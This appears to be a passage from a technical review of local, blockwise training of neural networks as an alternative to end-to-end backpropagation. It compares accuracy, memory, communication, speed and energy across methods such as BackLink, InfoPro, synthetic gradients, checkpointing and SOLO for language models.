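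Shorter runs of 100 epochs show that overlap accounts for only part of the improvement. End-to-end training reached 65.7% accuracy. Isolated stages reached 60.9% with the usual small heads, 65.1% with one extra convolutional unit in each head, and 65.8% with two. Combining overlap with one extra unit per head gave 66.2%. Each feature in an early stage covers only a small patch of the image, and a deeper head can combine information from these patches before making a prediction.

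In these runs, deeper heads alone closed the gap with end-to-end training. Overlap may matter more when the network is split into more blocks. In a modified ResNet with six stages, isolated training trailed end-to-end training by 14 points and overlapping training trailed it by 0.2.

Guo, Eltawil and colleagues (2022), in *BackLink*, let errors cross the boundary but stop them after a set number of layers. The last layer $n$ of a block receives a mixture of two errors:

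$$\delta_n = \sigma'(z_n) \odot \left[ \alpha\, W_c^{\top} \delta_c + (1-\alpha)\, W_{n+1}^{\top} \delta_{n+1} \right].$$

A block can learn from a mixture of two error signals, with the constant $\alpha$ setting the proportions. One signal comes from the block's own classifier, which has weights $W_c$ and error $\delta_c$, and the other comes from the first layer of the next block. The error from the next block can travel down one to four layers, counting each residual unit as one layer.

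For ResNet-32 in four blocks with convolutional heads, a link of four units lowered the CIFAR-10 error from 10.6% to 7.6%, compared with 6.9% for end-to-end training. But the link is long for this network, because four units make up a whole block. Each error signal therefore passes through eight units, half the network, as it would with only two isolated blocks.

The table shows the same comparison at three lengths. The number of units is the farthest an error signal can travel, not counting the head. The other columns give the CIFAR-10 error in per cent, and the figures for the linear heads are averages over five runs.

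| Units an error crosses | Isolated blocks, linear heads | Shorter linked blocks, linear heads | Isolated blocks, convolutional heads | Shorter linked blocks, convolutional heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.6 | 20.2 | 13.6 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 15.0 | 16.2 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| 8 | 10.4 | 10.6 | 8.0 | 7.6 |

Linked blocks do about as well as isolated blocks twice as long, so nearly all of BackLink's gain on this network comes from backpropagating through more layers. A block's linked layers also can't finish updating until the next block's error arrives.

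### Predicting the error before it arrives

Synthetic gradients avoid this wait by predicting the error that backpropagation would eventually return. Jaderberg and colleagues gave each block a small network that makes this prediction from the block's output, so the block can update at once. When the real error arrives from above, the small network learns from the difference between the two. This is the only method here that trains every block to reduce the single loss at the output.

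In the one-neuron-per-layer network from the start, the first layer's activity was 1 and the true error there was 6, so the predictor has to learn to output 6 for an activity of 1. If it outputs 4, the gradient for the first weight is $4 \times 2 = 8$ instead of 12, which is too small but has the right sign. If training then changes the last weight from −1 to −0.5, the output becomes −1.5, the output error becomes −0.5, and the true error at the first layer falls to 0.75. The first layer's activity is still 1, so the predictor now has to learn a different output for the same activity. It has to adjust like this whenever later weights change, whereas a local classifier's target is the label, which stays the same.

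The prediction is also large. A layer with 128 feature maps of 32 by 32 pixels has 131,072 activities, and the predictor has to output an error for each, whereas a classifier for ten classes outputs ten scores. The predictor can therefore need as much computation as the block itself. Its training still depends on errors from the layers above, so the machine has to store activities until those errors arrive.

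Belilovsky and colleagues repeated one of the original CIFAR-10 experiments on synthetic gradients, with a three-layer network and the same low learning rate. Decoupled greedy learning, which trains each block on a local objective, reached a clearly higher test accuracy and a lower training loss than synthetic gradients, which estimate the gradient of the final loss. It also generalized better than ordinary backpropagation. Synthetic gradients diverged at the larger learning rates usual for convolutional networks.

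### Accuracy and the distance an error travels

Five of these methods have been tested on the same task, training a ResNet-32 split into 16 blocks on CIFAR-10, where training with simple linear heads is 17.2 percentage points behind end-to-end training. The gaps in the table are also in percentage points and are for this task unless noted otherwise. They come from different papers, whose end-to-end error rates range from 6.3% to 7.4%.

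| Method | What crosses the boundary, besides activities going forward | Does update locking return? | Gap to end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled greedy learning | Nothing | Only within the block and head | 8.8 |
| InfoPro | Nothing, but each block needs the original image | Only within the block and heads | 5.4 |
| Wider layers | Nothing | Only within the layer and head | −1.2 (four layers, 32× width, decaying learning rate) |
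| AugLocal | Nothing during training; the head copies the design of later layers | Partly, through heads of up to five units | 0.3 |
| Momentum Auxiliary Network | Weights of the next block's first layer | Only within the block and head | 2.7 |
| LoCo | Errors, one stage back | Partly, since each stage waits for the next | 0.3 (ImageNet, ResNet-50 in four stages) |
| BackLink | Errors, one unit back | Partly, since each block waits for the next | 5.5 (linked blocks, convolutional heads) |
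| Synthetic gradients | Errors, to train the predictors | Not for the blocks, but the predictors wait | Wider than for decoupled greedy learning (three layers) |

The distance that each error travels is a better guide to accuracy than the amount of information that crosses a boundary between blocks. AugLocal sends nothing back across boundaries and has the smallest gap to backpropagation on ResNet-32, while BackLink sends real errors back and does no better than InfoPro. In AugLocal, the error passes through up to five units of the head before it reaches the block, so the first block learns from a backward pass through six units, compared with 16 in the full network. When Ma and colleagues lengthened the longest heads on ResNet-110 from one unit to five, accuracy rose with every added unit, from 91.0% to 94.0%.

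As with any deep head, this makes training only partly local, but in a 110-layer network each error travels through only about a tenth of the depth.

Some gains don't depend on a longer path. InfoPro's reconstruction term lowered the error by two points with the same classifier. Following the next layer's weights slowly, instead of copying them at each step, lowered the error by 1.9 points without adding a layer. Both gains are small compared with the eight points that Wang and colleagues gained by replacing a linear head with a convolutional one.

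## What local training saves in memory, communication and time

Local training usually produces a somewhat less accurate network than backpropagation, so whether it is worth using on a computer depends on what it saves. Some researchers have estimated the savings by counting operations and stored numbers. Others have measured memory, time and energy on real machines, and have usually found smaller savings.

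### How much less a machine has to store

Take a network of $L$ layers, each with activities that fill $A$ gigabytes for one batch. Under backpropagation, the machine keeps all of them until the error comes back, so it needs about $LA$. With $K$ isolated blocks of equal length, it runs the first block forward, computes the local loss, passes the error back through the block and updates the weights. It can then discard everything except the block's output, which becomes the next block's input. At any moment, it holds one block's activities plus those of the head, $H$:

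$$M_{\text{end-to-end}} \approx LA, \qquad M_{\text{local}} \approx \frac{LA}{K} + H.$$

With 24 layers of 0.5 GB each, end-to-end training needs 12 GB, while training in four blocks of six layers needs 3 GB plus memory for the head. A linear classifier on averaged feature maps adds almost no memory, so the saving is close to 75%. A head with five full-sized layers adds 2.5 GB and reduces the saving to 54%. If the first block's head were as long as the 18 layers above it, there would be no saving.

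The formula leaves out the weights, their gradients and the optimizer's records, which take the same memory under both methods when all the blocks train simultaneously. If they fill 4 GB in this example, backpropagation needs 16 GB in total and local training needs 7 GB plus the head, so local training saves only 56% even with a tiny head. Layers also differ in size, and the largest block determines the peak. Giving each block its own machine divides the activities among the machines but doesn't reduce their total.

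### Counting memory traffic and operations

Mostafa and colleagues counted how many numbers a processor must exchange with external memory. Let layer $i$ have $P_i$ weights and $A_i$ activities per batch, and let each of its neurons feed $R_i$ neurons in the next layer. With $C$ classes and fixed random heads, one batch requires:

| Method | Numbers read | Numbers written | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
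| Backpropagation | $\sum (2P_i + A_i)$ | $\sum (P_i + A_i)$ | $\sum 3R_iA_i$ |
| Local errors | $\sum P_i$ | $\sum P_i$ | $\sum (2R_i + 2C)A_i$ |

With backpropagation, the processor reads a layer's weights from external memory twice, for the forward and backward passes, and writes the updated weights once. It also writes the activities to external memory and reads them back. With local errors, it reads the weights once, writes the updated ones and keeps the activities on the chip. For a layer with one million weights and ten million activities, this reduces the traffic from 23 million numbers to 2 million, assuming the chip can hold all the layer's weights and activities at once.

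The number of multiplications falls less, and sometimes rises. Backpropagation needs three rounds of multiplications: the forward pass, the weight gradients, and the error for the layer below. Local training skips the third round but runs the head forward and backward. If every layer has the same number of activities, this reduces the total when $C$ is less than half the average $R_i$. With $R_i = 1{,}000$, the count per activity falls from 3,000 to 2,020 for ten classes but rises to 4,000 for 1,000 classes.

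The heads could also use up much of the memory saving. In the CIFAR-10 network from 2017, the first layer has 7,200 weights. After pooling, it produces 96 feature maps of up to 16 by 16 pixels, so a head for ten classes can need almost 250,000 weights. The fixed random heads of Mostafa and colleagues avoid this because the processor can regenerate their weights from one 32-bit seed per layer, whereas it has to store and move the weights of trained heads.

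All these figures are counts. Mostafa and colleagues ran their experiments on conventional hardware and did not measure traffic or energy.

### Measured memory, and the main alternative

Wang and colleagues measured how much GPU memory InfoPro needs. They trained ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 in batches of 1,024 images and split the network into blocks that each used about the same memory. They also tested gradient checkpointing, the usual way to save memory when training without local losses.

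| Method | Memory (GB) | Share of end-to-end | Test error (%) | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 9.40 | 100% | 6.50 | – |
| Gradient checkpointing | 3.91 | 42% | 6.50 | 27.5% |
| InfoPro, 2 blocks | 5.38 | 57% | 6.41 | 1.1% |
| InfoPro, 3 blocks | 4.22 | 45% | 6.74 | 7.5% |
| InfoPro, 4 blocks | 3.52 | 37% | 6.93 | 13.4% |

Without heads or weights, the formula gives 50%, 33% and 25% for two, three and four blocks, and the measured shares are 7 to 12 percentage points higher. On STL-10, four blocks needed 38% of the end-to-end memory and had a slightly lower error (21.2% compared with 22.3%).

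On ImageNet, training in two blocks cut memory use by about 40% without reducing accuracy. ResNet-152 needed 26.3 GB per processor when trained end to end but only 15.5 GB in two blocks, which fits on a 16 GB card. The saved memory also allows training on larger images. For a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, training in two blocks with larger image crops used 17.0 GB and scored 80.3% on a measure of overlap with the correct regions. End-to-end training with smaller crops used 19.4 GB and scored 79.1%. Checkpointing could also have made room for larger crops, but Wang and colleagues did not include it in that comparison.

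Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, developed checkpointing into a general method for neural networks. It divides the layers into segments and works as follows:

1. During the forward pass, the machine keeps only the activities at the boundaries between segments and discards the rest.
2. When the error reaches a segment, the machine runs that segment forward again from its stored input, which restores the missing activities.
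3. It then runs backpropagation through the segment, discards the activities again and moves to the segment below.

Checkpointing $n$ equal layers in $k$ segments requires storing about $n/k$ layers' activities for the current segment and $k$ more for the boundaries. The total, $n/k + k$, is smallest at $k = \sqrt{n}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{n}$. For 24 layers and four segments, the total is 10 layers' activities, which reduces the earlier 12 GB to 5 GB. Four isolated blocks need 3 GB plus the head, so they use less memory than checkpointing only if the head needs less than 2 GB.

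Checkpointing requires one extra forward pass. A backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so the extra pass increases the work by about a third. Chen and colleagues measured about 30% more running time, and reduced the memory for a 1,000-layer residual network from 48 GB to 7 GB, partly by reusing memory more efficiently. Checkpointing doesn't affect accuracy because it leaves the gradients unchanged, and it needs no extra heads or new loss.

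On ResNet-110, the choice between InfoPro and checkpointing is therefore close. With four blocks, InfoPro uses 10% less memory than checkpointing and adds about half as much time, but its error is 0.4 points higher. Much of local training's apparent memory advantage comes from comparing it with backpropagation that stores every activation.

### Running the blocks in parallel

Suppose four machines each hold one block. With local losses, the first machine can train on batch 5 while the second trains on batch 4, the third on batch 3 and the fourth on batch 2. After the first few batches, every machine stays busy.

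Engineers can pipeline backpropagation in a similar way by cutting each batch into smaller pieces, but the machines normally update only after the whole batch has gone forward and back. With four machines and eight pieces, the forward pass takes 11 steps because the last machine starts three steps late. Each machine is idle for three of those steps, and the backward pass adds similar idle time. Adding more pieces of the same size reduces the share of time the machines are idle, but it makes the batch larger.

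In a small test, Wang and colleagues trained two InfoPro blocks in parallel on two graphics processors. This was 1.5 times as fast as end-to-end training that split each batch between the same two processors.

Laskin, Metz and colleagues (2020), in *Parallel Training of Deep Networks with Local Updates*, studied what local training could gain with almost unlimited hardware. The standard way to use more processors is to split larger batches among them, but beyond a certain batch size, doubling the batch no longer halves the number of training steps. Local training can also use extra processors to run the layers in parallel.

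Laskin and colleagues compared backpropagation with local training that used one block per layer, overlapping blocks like those in LoCo, or networks cut into two or three blocks. For each method, they counted the total operations needed to reach a target loss or accuracy, which they call the cost. They also counted the operations that have to happen one after another, as a measure of time. This second count assumes that every example in a batch, and every block under local training, has its own processor, which they acknowledge isn't strictly possible.

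Let $f$ be the cost of running one layer forward, $a$ the cost of running a head forward, and $b$ the cost of the backward pass relative to the forward pass. Ignoring the small cost of the optimizer, the operations per example that must run in sequence are

$$\text{backpropagation: } (1+b)(Lf + a), \qquad \text{one block per layer: } (1+b)(f + a).$$

With one block for each of the $L$ layers, the total computation is $L$ times the sequential computation. In the eight-layer fully connected network, the local classifiers need so little computation that the number of sequential operations per step falls by a factor of almost eight, while the total stays nearly the same. In ResNet-50, split into 17 blocks, each local classifier needs about 62% as much computation as an average block. The number of sequential operations therefore falls by a factor of 11 instead of 17, and the total rises by 56%.

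These formulas cover only one training step, and a method with a worse training signal may need more steps. Laskin and colleagues therefore trained each network with many optimizer settings and batch sizes, up to 524,288 examples, and kept the best combinations of computation and time.

The largest gain came from the fully connected network, which had 4,096 neurons per layer and was trained on CIFAR-10. Local methods reached a given training loss up to ten times faster than backpropagation, which was not the best choice at any budget. Running eight layers in parallel can make training at most eight times faster, so local training presumably needed fewer steps as well. Lower training loss doesn't show that the network classified new images well.

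The second network was a Transformer with four layers and six million weights, trained to predict the next piece of a word in a large text collection. Local methods reached an easy target loss of 5.0 about four times faster than backpropagation, where a lower loss means better predictions. At 4.0 and 3.9, only overlapping blocks were still faster, by about two times, and backpropagation needed fewer total operations when more time was available. Most of the trained models never reached 3.8, and backpropagation achieved the best final loss.

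On ImageNet, local training gave ResNet-50 modest speedups in reaching 50%, 60% and 70% accuracy, but backpropagation was the most efficient method for reaching 74%. Of the local arrangements, only the one with two blocks came close to backpropagation's best accuracy. The local methods compared better with backpropagation when judged by accuracy on the training images, which suggests that they overfitted more. They also used less of the network's capacity. When Laskin and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images random labels, a ResNet-18 trained by backpropagation memorized the labels better than one trained greedily.

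### What the parallel version gained on real chips

Laskin and colleagues, several of whom worked at the chipmaker Graphcore, also built a prototype on four or eight of the company's Intelligence Processing Units. They used it to train residual networks on ImageNet, with one block of several layers on each chip. Local training processed between 8% and 41% more images per second than pipelined backpropagation, a much smaller gain than the counted speedups.

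The gain in speed depends on the batch size. With ResNet-50 on eight chips, local training was 32% faster when backpropagation collected 16 small batches before each update. With 32 small batches, which fill the pipeline better, the advantage fell to 12%. These figures measure only images per second. If local training needs more images to reach the same accuracy, or never reaches it, the advantage in training time is smaller.

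For ResNet-34 on four chips, local training halved the data the chips exchanged per batch of 32 images, from 86.4 MB to 43.2 MB, because they sent activities up through the network without sending errors back.

The memory saved by local training again depended on which form of backpropagation it was compared with. ResNet-34 needed an average of 1,221 MB per chip with ordinary pipelined backpropagation, 581 MB with backpropagation that recomputed activities instead of storing them, and 565 MB with local training. In one ResNet-50 test, recomputing even made training slightly faster, because storing and retrieving activities also takes time.

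### Sending less between a client and a server

Halving the data sent between blocks matters more when the blocks are far apart. In split learning, a client such as a hospital or a phone keeps its data and trains the first layers of a network, while a server trains the rest. The client normally sends its activities and labels to the server, then waits for a gradient of the same size as the activities.

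In *Decoupled Split Learning via Auxiliary Loss*, Zihad, Owino and colleagues (2026) gave the client a linear head so it could update without a gradient from the server. They split ResNet-110 after 12, 17 or 26 of its 54 residual units and trained it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 1, 5 or 10 clients. At the earliest split, the activations for one image take up about 65 kB, so sending 50,000 images' activations takes 3.3 GB. Standard split learning also sends back 3.3 GB of gradients, which the local head makes unnecessary.

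Peak memory fell by up to 58%, with the largest saving at the earliest cut. But each pass over the data took moderately longer, because the head added more computation time than was saved on communication, which had been only a small part of the total. On a slow connection, the local method might be faster.

Zihad and colleagues report accuracy on par with standard split learning. They trained for only 50 epochs at a low learning rate, which may have hidden a difference. When Wang and colleagues trained the same network fully on CIFAR-10, cutting it into two blocks with linear heads raised the error from 6.5% to 8.2%.

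### Energy on a large graphics processor

Counts of operations also leave out how much power a processor draws and how many passes over the data a method needs. *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (Spyra and Dzwinel, 2025) measured the energy used in almost 1,000 training runs on an Nvidia A100. One of its methods, Mono-Forward, trains each layer in turn, together with its own linear head.

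In a network with three layers of 2,000 neurons, Mono-Forward used 20% less energy than backpropagation on CIFAR-10 and 12.5% less on CIFAR-100 when both made about the same number of passes over the data. It was 1.1 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and equally accurate on CIFAR-100. When both methods trained until they stopped improving, Mono-Forward was more accurate by 3.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.0 points on CIFAR-100, but it took about four times as long and used 3.2 to 3.8 times as much energy. This network is weak at classifying images, reaching only 62.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with backpropagation, so the accuracy gain may not carry over to convolutional networks.

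The energy saving for the same number of passes came from lower power draw, since the runs took about the same time. The saving may shrink on a busier processor, because the A100 was idle for most of each run under both methods. Removing the backward pass is not enough to save energy, since Forward-Forward does so and used 4.1 to 6.3 times as much energy as backpropagation.

Mono-Forward also used about a quarter less memory (roughly 80 MiB). Most of the saving probably comes from the gradients and optimizer records, which sequential training needs for only one layer at a time. Spyra and Dzwinel attribute it to discarding activities sooner, but the activities of all three layers for a batch of 128 images take up only about 3 MiB.

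### Training on small chips

In *LocalTrain*, Ding, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a whole image network on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. The network had four convolutional layers, each with a trained head, and learned using only integers. They also ran backpropagation and two versions of local training on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor. The table gives the results for 50 passes over CIFAR-10.

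| Training | Accuracy (%) | Time (minutes) | Energy (kJ) | Peak memory (MiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, Jetson | 79.9 | 47.5 | 43.2 | 545 |
| Local, Jetson | 74.4 | 20.0 | 17.6 | 401 |
| Local with integers, Jetson | 76.6 | 41.9 | 32.9 | 298 |
| Local with integers, FPGA | 76.6 | 77.9 | 19.6 | – |

The first two rows use the same device and number format. Local training took 58% less time and 59% less energy than backpropagation, but was 5.4 points less accurate. Part of the saving comes from another change. The local runs froze the layers one by one from epoch 20 on, while backpropagation trained all of them to the end. In a separate test with integers, freezing reduced training time by 28% and raised accuracy by 6.4 points. If it reduced time by the same percentage here, local training without it would have taken about 28 minutes, still well below the 47.5 minutes for backpropagation.

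The FPGA used 40% less energy than the Jetson for the same integer method but took almost twice as long. The two energy figures cover different parts of each device, so they are only roughly comparable.

Ding and colleagues distinguish these measurements from savings they only calculated. Their local classifiers average each feature map over four regions, so the chip can store one error per region instead of one per pixel. This cuts the space the errors need by a factor of 64 to 256. But the prototype doesn't yet save this memory because it still reserves the full 32 MiB for errors.

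Some other on-chip results are still partly simulated. *Toward On-Chip Training of Spiking Neural Networks for Dense Event-Based Vision* (2026) reports 39.6% lower peak memory with local blocks, but its experiments ran on graphics processors and its energy figures are calculated.

Local losses could help more in hardware built from memristors, components that store a weight as their electrical conductance. An array of memristors multiplies its inputs by its weights as current flows through it. Backpropagation would need extra circuits to send signals through the array in reverse and to store activities. In *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026) used arrays of up to 8,064 devices to train two-layer classifiers that distinguish four species of bear. The inputs were 32 features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Forward-Forward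 reached 89.5% accuracy, a variant with a single forward pass reached 89.6%, and backpropagation reached 90.0%. The differences were not significant over five runs of each method.

The physical devices stored and changed the weights, but a conventional computer did the multiplications. The experiment shows that these devices can learn from local losses, but it did not measure the energy saved by leaving out the backward circuits. The weaker programming pulses used in the large array took about 11 times less energy than conventional weight updates, and Renaudineau and colleagues project that updates in a newer type of array would take 460 times less. They also used weaker pulses for backpropagation, so this saving is not specific to local training.

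## Local training of language models

A language model reads a text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A local head on an image network chooses among ten or perhaps a thousand classes, but one in a language model has to score tens of thousands of tokens at every position in the text. Its last step multiplies the features by a readout, a table with one row per token. With 32,768 tokens and 2,048 features, each readout has 67 million weights, and a network cut into four blocks needs three extra readouts.

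A large vocabulary also makes the contents of the readout matter more. The fixed random heads of Mostafa and colleagues had far more features than classes. But 384 features can't produce every combination of 32,768 scores, so it matters which tokens have similar rows in the readout, and a random table assigns rows without regard to which words are alike. *SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared random readouts with trained ones. Random readouts did almost no harm to image networks when there were fewer classes than features, but they raised the perplexity of language models by 20% to 33%. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss, so a model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 options.

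Until recently, the main evidence on language came from Laskin and colleagues, whose small Transformers trained faster with local losses than with backpropagation but did not reach as low a loss. Two studies from autumn 2026 used much larger models.

### What each cut costs

Moon and colleagues trained two Transformers from scratch on educational web pages, one with 12 layers and about 125 million weights and the other with 24 layers and about 400 million. They trained each model end to end, in two blocks, and in four blocks. They used 20 training tokens per weight (2.7 and 7.5 billion tokens), a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation. They compared the versions by the loss at the network's final output layer on new text.

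They also varied the heads. The simplest was a small feedforward network followed by a readout. A larger head added a Transformer layer before the feedforward network, which let it combine information from different positions in the text. In a third version, the first block's head also had to predict the token after next. The table shows how much higher the loss was with each version than with end-to-end training, in nats per token (the unit for a loss that uses natural logarithms).

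| Model | Blocks | Small head | Transformer head | Transformer head, two tokens at first block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 2 | 0.046 | 0.028 | 0.017 |
| 125M | 4 | 0.132 | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| 400M | 2 | 0.041 | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| 400M | 4 | 0.112 | 0.075 | 0.062 |

The end-to-end losses were 2.771 nats for the smaller model and 2.418 for the larger one. The largest gap in the table, 0.132 nats, raises the smaller model's perplexity from 16.0 to 18.2. The smallest gap for the larger 400M model raises its perplexity from 11.2 to 11.5.

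Going from two blocks to four more than doubles the gap in every case. The effect of model size is less clear. With four blocks, the gap is smaller at 400M for all three heads, but with two blocks it is slightly larger for two of the heads. Each figure comes from a single random seed. Two runs with identical settings differed by about 0.0025 nats, so differences of 0.003 or 0.004 mean little.

Moon and colleagues also tracked the loss of each head during training. With four blocks, the curves nearly coincided. Even the first block's head, with only a quarter of the network's layers below it, came close to the full network's loss. A larger head lowered all the curves but left them close together. Moon and colleagues call this representation myopia, meaning that each block learns to predict the next token itself and does little to prepare features for the blocks above. The pattern is consistent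 with both information collapse and a lack of backward feature correction, and these measurements aren't enough to distinguish between them.

Predicting two tokens was meant to make blocks keep information useful further ahead, but it helped only at the first boundary. At 400M parameters with four blocks, the gap was 0.075 nats when every head predicted one token, 0.062 when the first head predicted two, and 0.086 when all three local heads did. Moon and colleagues suggest that the many layers above the first boundary can use broader features. Near the output, few layers remain to do so, and the token after next is so hard to predict (about 4.5 nats, compared with about 3 for the next token) that predicting it mostly interferes with training.

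Moon and colleagues got much worse results with a contrastive loss in the style of Greedy InfoMax, which trains a block to pick out its own later activity from a set of candidates. When the candidates came from the same text, the block could solve the task by encoding each token's position, and the finished model learned almost nothing about language, with a loss of 7.3 nats. They then took the candidates from the same position in other texts and added next-token prediction, but the block could solve this task by recognizing the document. A single cut raised the loss by 0.154 nats, more than three cuts had with the simplest heads.

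### The price of a vocabulary-sized head

Splitting a model into blocks reduces memory per machine less than proportionally, because every block needs a readout. At 400M parameters, peak memory per machine was 29.2 GiB with end-to-end training, 19.1 to 21.0 GiB with two blocks, and 14.5 to 15.8 GiB with four, about half the end-to-end figure. The data crossing each boundary also halves, from 4 KiB to 2 KiB per token.

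The heads also add a lot of computation. A single readout takes 16% as much computation as end-to-end training of the whole network in the 125M model, and 7% in the 400M model. With four blocks, the three Transformer heads add 78% at 125M and 39% at 400M. Predicting a second token at the first block uses its readout twice, which raises the totals to 97% and 48%. In the 125M model, each Transformer head takes more computation to train than the three layers below it.

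The gaps in the table don't account for this extra computation, because Moon and colleagues trained every version on the same number of tokens, not with the same amount of computation. With 97% more computation, backpropagation could have trained the 125M model on almost twice as much text, so the gap at equal computation would be wider. The overhead shrinks as models grow, since the vocabulary stays the same size while the rest of the network gets larger.

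### One readout for every block

Yin and colleagues looked for a cheaper and better readout by comparing the gradients that reach a block's output $h_k$ under the two methods. Let $W$ be the network's final readout and $W_k$ the private readout of block $k$'s head. Then

$$g_k^{\text{end-to-end}} = M_k^{\top} W^{\top} \delta, \qquad g_k^{\text{local}} = J_k^{\top} W_k^{\top} \delta_k.$$

Each gradient is a product of three factors, which act from right to left:

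- The residual, $\delta$ or $\delta_k$, is the error in the token scores. Backpropagation uses the error of the network's final prediction, and local training uses that of the head's own.
- The readout, $W^{\top}$ or $W_k^{\top}$, turns this error in the tokens into an error in the features.
- The path, $M_k^{\top}$ or $J_k^{\top}$, carries the error back to the block, through all the layers above under backpropagation but only through the head under local training.

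A block has to wait for $\delta$ and $M_k$, because the upper layers compute them from the current text. The readout $W$ is a stored table that changes by only about 0.1% per step after the start of training, so a slightly old copy is good enough.

SOLO, short for shared-output local learning, replaces every private readout with such a copy. One training step works as follows:

1. A block processes the text, and its head predicts the next token through the copy of $W$.
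2. The local loss updates the block, the head's own layers and one number that scales the head's scores. It doesn't change the copy.
3. The block discards its stored activities and passes its output to the next block.
4. The last block predicts through $W$ itself, and only its loss updates $W$. The heads use the new version at the next step.

Sharing the readout might help because later blocks would not have to move evidence between features. Suppose the final readout scores "Paris" from feature 1, but the first block's private readout scores it from feature 2. The first block then learns to put its evidence for "Paris" in feature 2. Transformer layers add their results to their input, so the evidence stays there until a later block moves it. With a shared readout, the first block puts it in feature 1 from the start.

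Yin and colleagues trained 24-layer models with 340 million to 2 billion weights, all on 15 billion tokens, and gave each local head two Transformer layers. The table shows perplexity per word on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, averaged over three seeds.

| Weights | Tokens per weight | End-to-end | SOLO, 2 blocks | SOLO, 4 blocks | Private readouts, 2 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
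| 340M | 44 | 28.04 | 29.05 | 31.19 | 29.47 |
| 1.3B | 12 | 21.61 | 22.29 | 23.59 | 22.73 |
| 2B | 7.5 | 20.93 | 21.57 | 22.21 | – |

On six tests of reasoning and language understanding without further training, the 2B model averaged 46.1% when trained end to end, 45.8% when trained locally in two blocks, and 45.3% in four. This is the first time language models with more than a billion weights have been trained locally from scratch.

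The relative gap in perplexity also narrows with size, from 3.6% to 3.1% with two blocks and from 11.2% to 6.1% with four. But the larger models were trained on much less text per weight. The 2B model was trained on 7.5 tokens per weight, well under half of what Moon and colleagues used, and this seems to have hurt its end-to-end baseline. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the baseline's perplexity was worse at 2B (22.7) than at 1.3B (20.0). SOLO's perplexity with two blocks hardly changed, so the gap on this test almost disappeared mainly because the baseline got worse.

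Training for longer would not necessarily widen the gap. In the 340M and 1.3B runs, it formed within the first 2 billion tokens and then stayed nearly flat. The heads add 11% to 13% more computation with two blocks and 31.5% for the 2B model with four, and this comparison also matches only the number of tokens, not the computation. Without the heads, the 2B model could train on 31.5% more text with the same computation, which would probably help an undertrained model a good deal.

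Private readouts also worked at 1.3B, with a perplexity only 0.44 higher than SOLO's. Local training at this size therefore doesn't require a shared readout, although sharing one lowers perplexity. Yin and colleagues did not test private readouts at 2B.

### Testing the readout on its own

Sharing has a much larger effect in small models. Yin and colleagues trained a 40-million-weight model in four blocks for one pass over WikiText-103, a larger set of Wikipedia articles, and changed only the heads' readouts.

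| Readout in the local heads | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None (end-to-end training) | 67.1 |
| Shared copy of $W$ | 70.1 |
| Private, trained | 75.4 |
| Copy of $W$, rotated differently for each head | 77.4 |
| One random table for all heads | 94.6 |
| A different random table for each head | 98.8 |

Rotating $W$ keeps the relations between tokens but changes which combinations of features represent them. Rotation raised perplexity by seven points, making the model worse than one with private readouts. If the heads needed only a well-trained table, rotation would do little harm, because a head could learn to compensate. Heads evidently benefit from using the same coordinates, and even a random table works better when all the heads share it.

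Deeper heads did not make up for the lack of a shared readout. At three model sizes, from 40 to 256 million weights, private readouts had 5% to 8% higher perplexity than shared ones at every head depth tested. Sharing the readout also brought local gradients closer to those of backpropagation. The cosine between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, was 0.32 with random readouts, 0.52 with private ones and 0.70 with SOLO's shared readout.

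Sharing the readout between blocks made no consistent difference on images. A ResNet-50 split into two blocks reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet with a shared readout and 76.3% with separate ones. This fits the explanation that sharing helps language models because of their large vocabulary.

SOLO hasn't removed the myopia that Moon and colleagues found. In the 1.3B model with four blocks, the heads and the final output had WikiText perplexities of 28.2, 24.8, 24.2 and 23.6 from bottom to top. Nearly three quarters of the improvement after the first block came from the second, so the upper half added little.

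### Is a shared readout still local?

SOLO meets the definition of local training used so far, because no gradient crosses a block boundary. But the blocks are no longer independent, because training the last block changes $W$, which is copied to all the earlier blocks. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the copy is "still a backward channel", but note that, unlike feedback alignment, it carries no error for the current example, only weights that summarize past training.

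The experiments suggest that up-to-date information from the last block matters less than a good shared table. Using copies of the readout up to 50 steps old changed perplexity by at most 0.4%. In another test on the 40M model, Yin and colleagues froze the readout from a finished SOLO run and used it to train a new model, so the local heads received nothing from the new model's last block during training. Perplexity was 65.4, compared with 70.6 for a live copy and 67.1 for end-to-end training. The comparison favors the frozen readout because it had already learned from the same text.

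In practice, SOLO keeps the main benefit of isolation, since a block doesn't have to wait for the layers above it. But it brings back weight transport, because every head sends its error through an exact copy of weights from the top of the network.

### When SOLO is faster

In pipelined backpropagation, the first machine has to store activities for several small batches while it waits for the first error to return. With SOLO, it stores activities for only one. On eight processors, this cut the peak memory for activities from 17.4 GB to 2.5 GB.

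With the freed memory, each small batch can be larger, which uses a processor more efficiently. Pipelined backpropagation gains less from this, because the same total batch then splits into fewer pieces and the machines spend more time idle. With each method at its best setting, SOLO processed 72,900 tokens per second and pipelined backpropagation 50,600, a speedup of 1.44 times. When the heads received a new copy of $W$ at every step, as in the pretraining runs, the best speedup was 1.19 times.

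These figures come from a 1.2-billion-weight model with 96 narrow layers and a vocabulary of 8,192, running on synthetic tokens. Having many layers per block and a small vocabulary reduces the heads' share of the computation. On a 24-layer model like those used for pretraining, with equal small batches, SOLO ran at only 0.72 to 0.91 times the speed of pipelined backpropagation. Yin and colleagues did not compare SOLO with some newer pipeline schedules that split the backward pass to fill the idle time.

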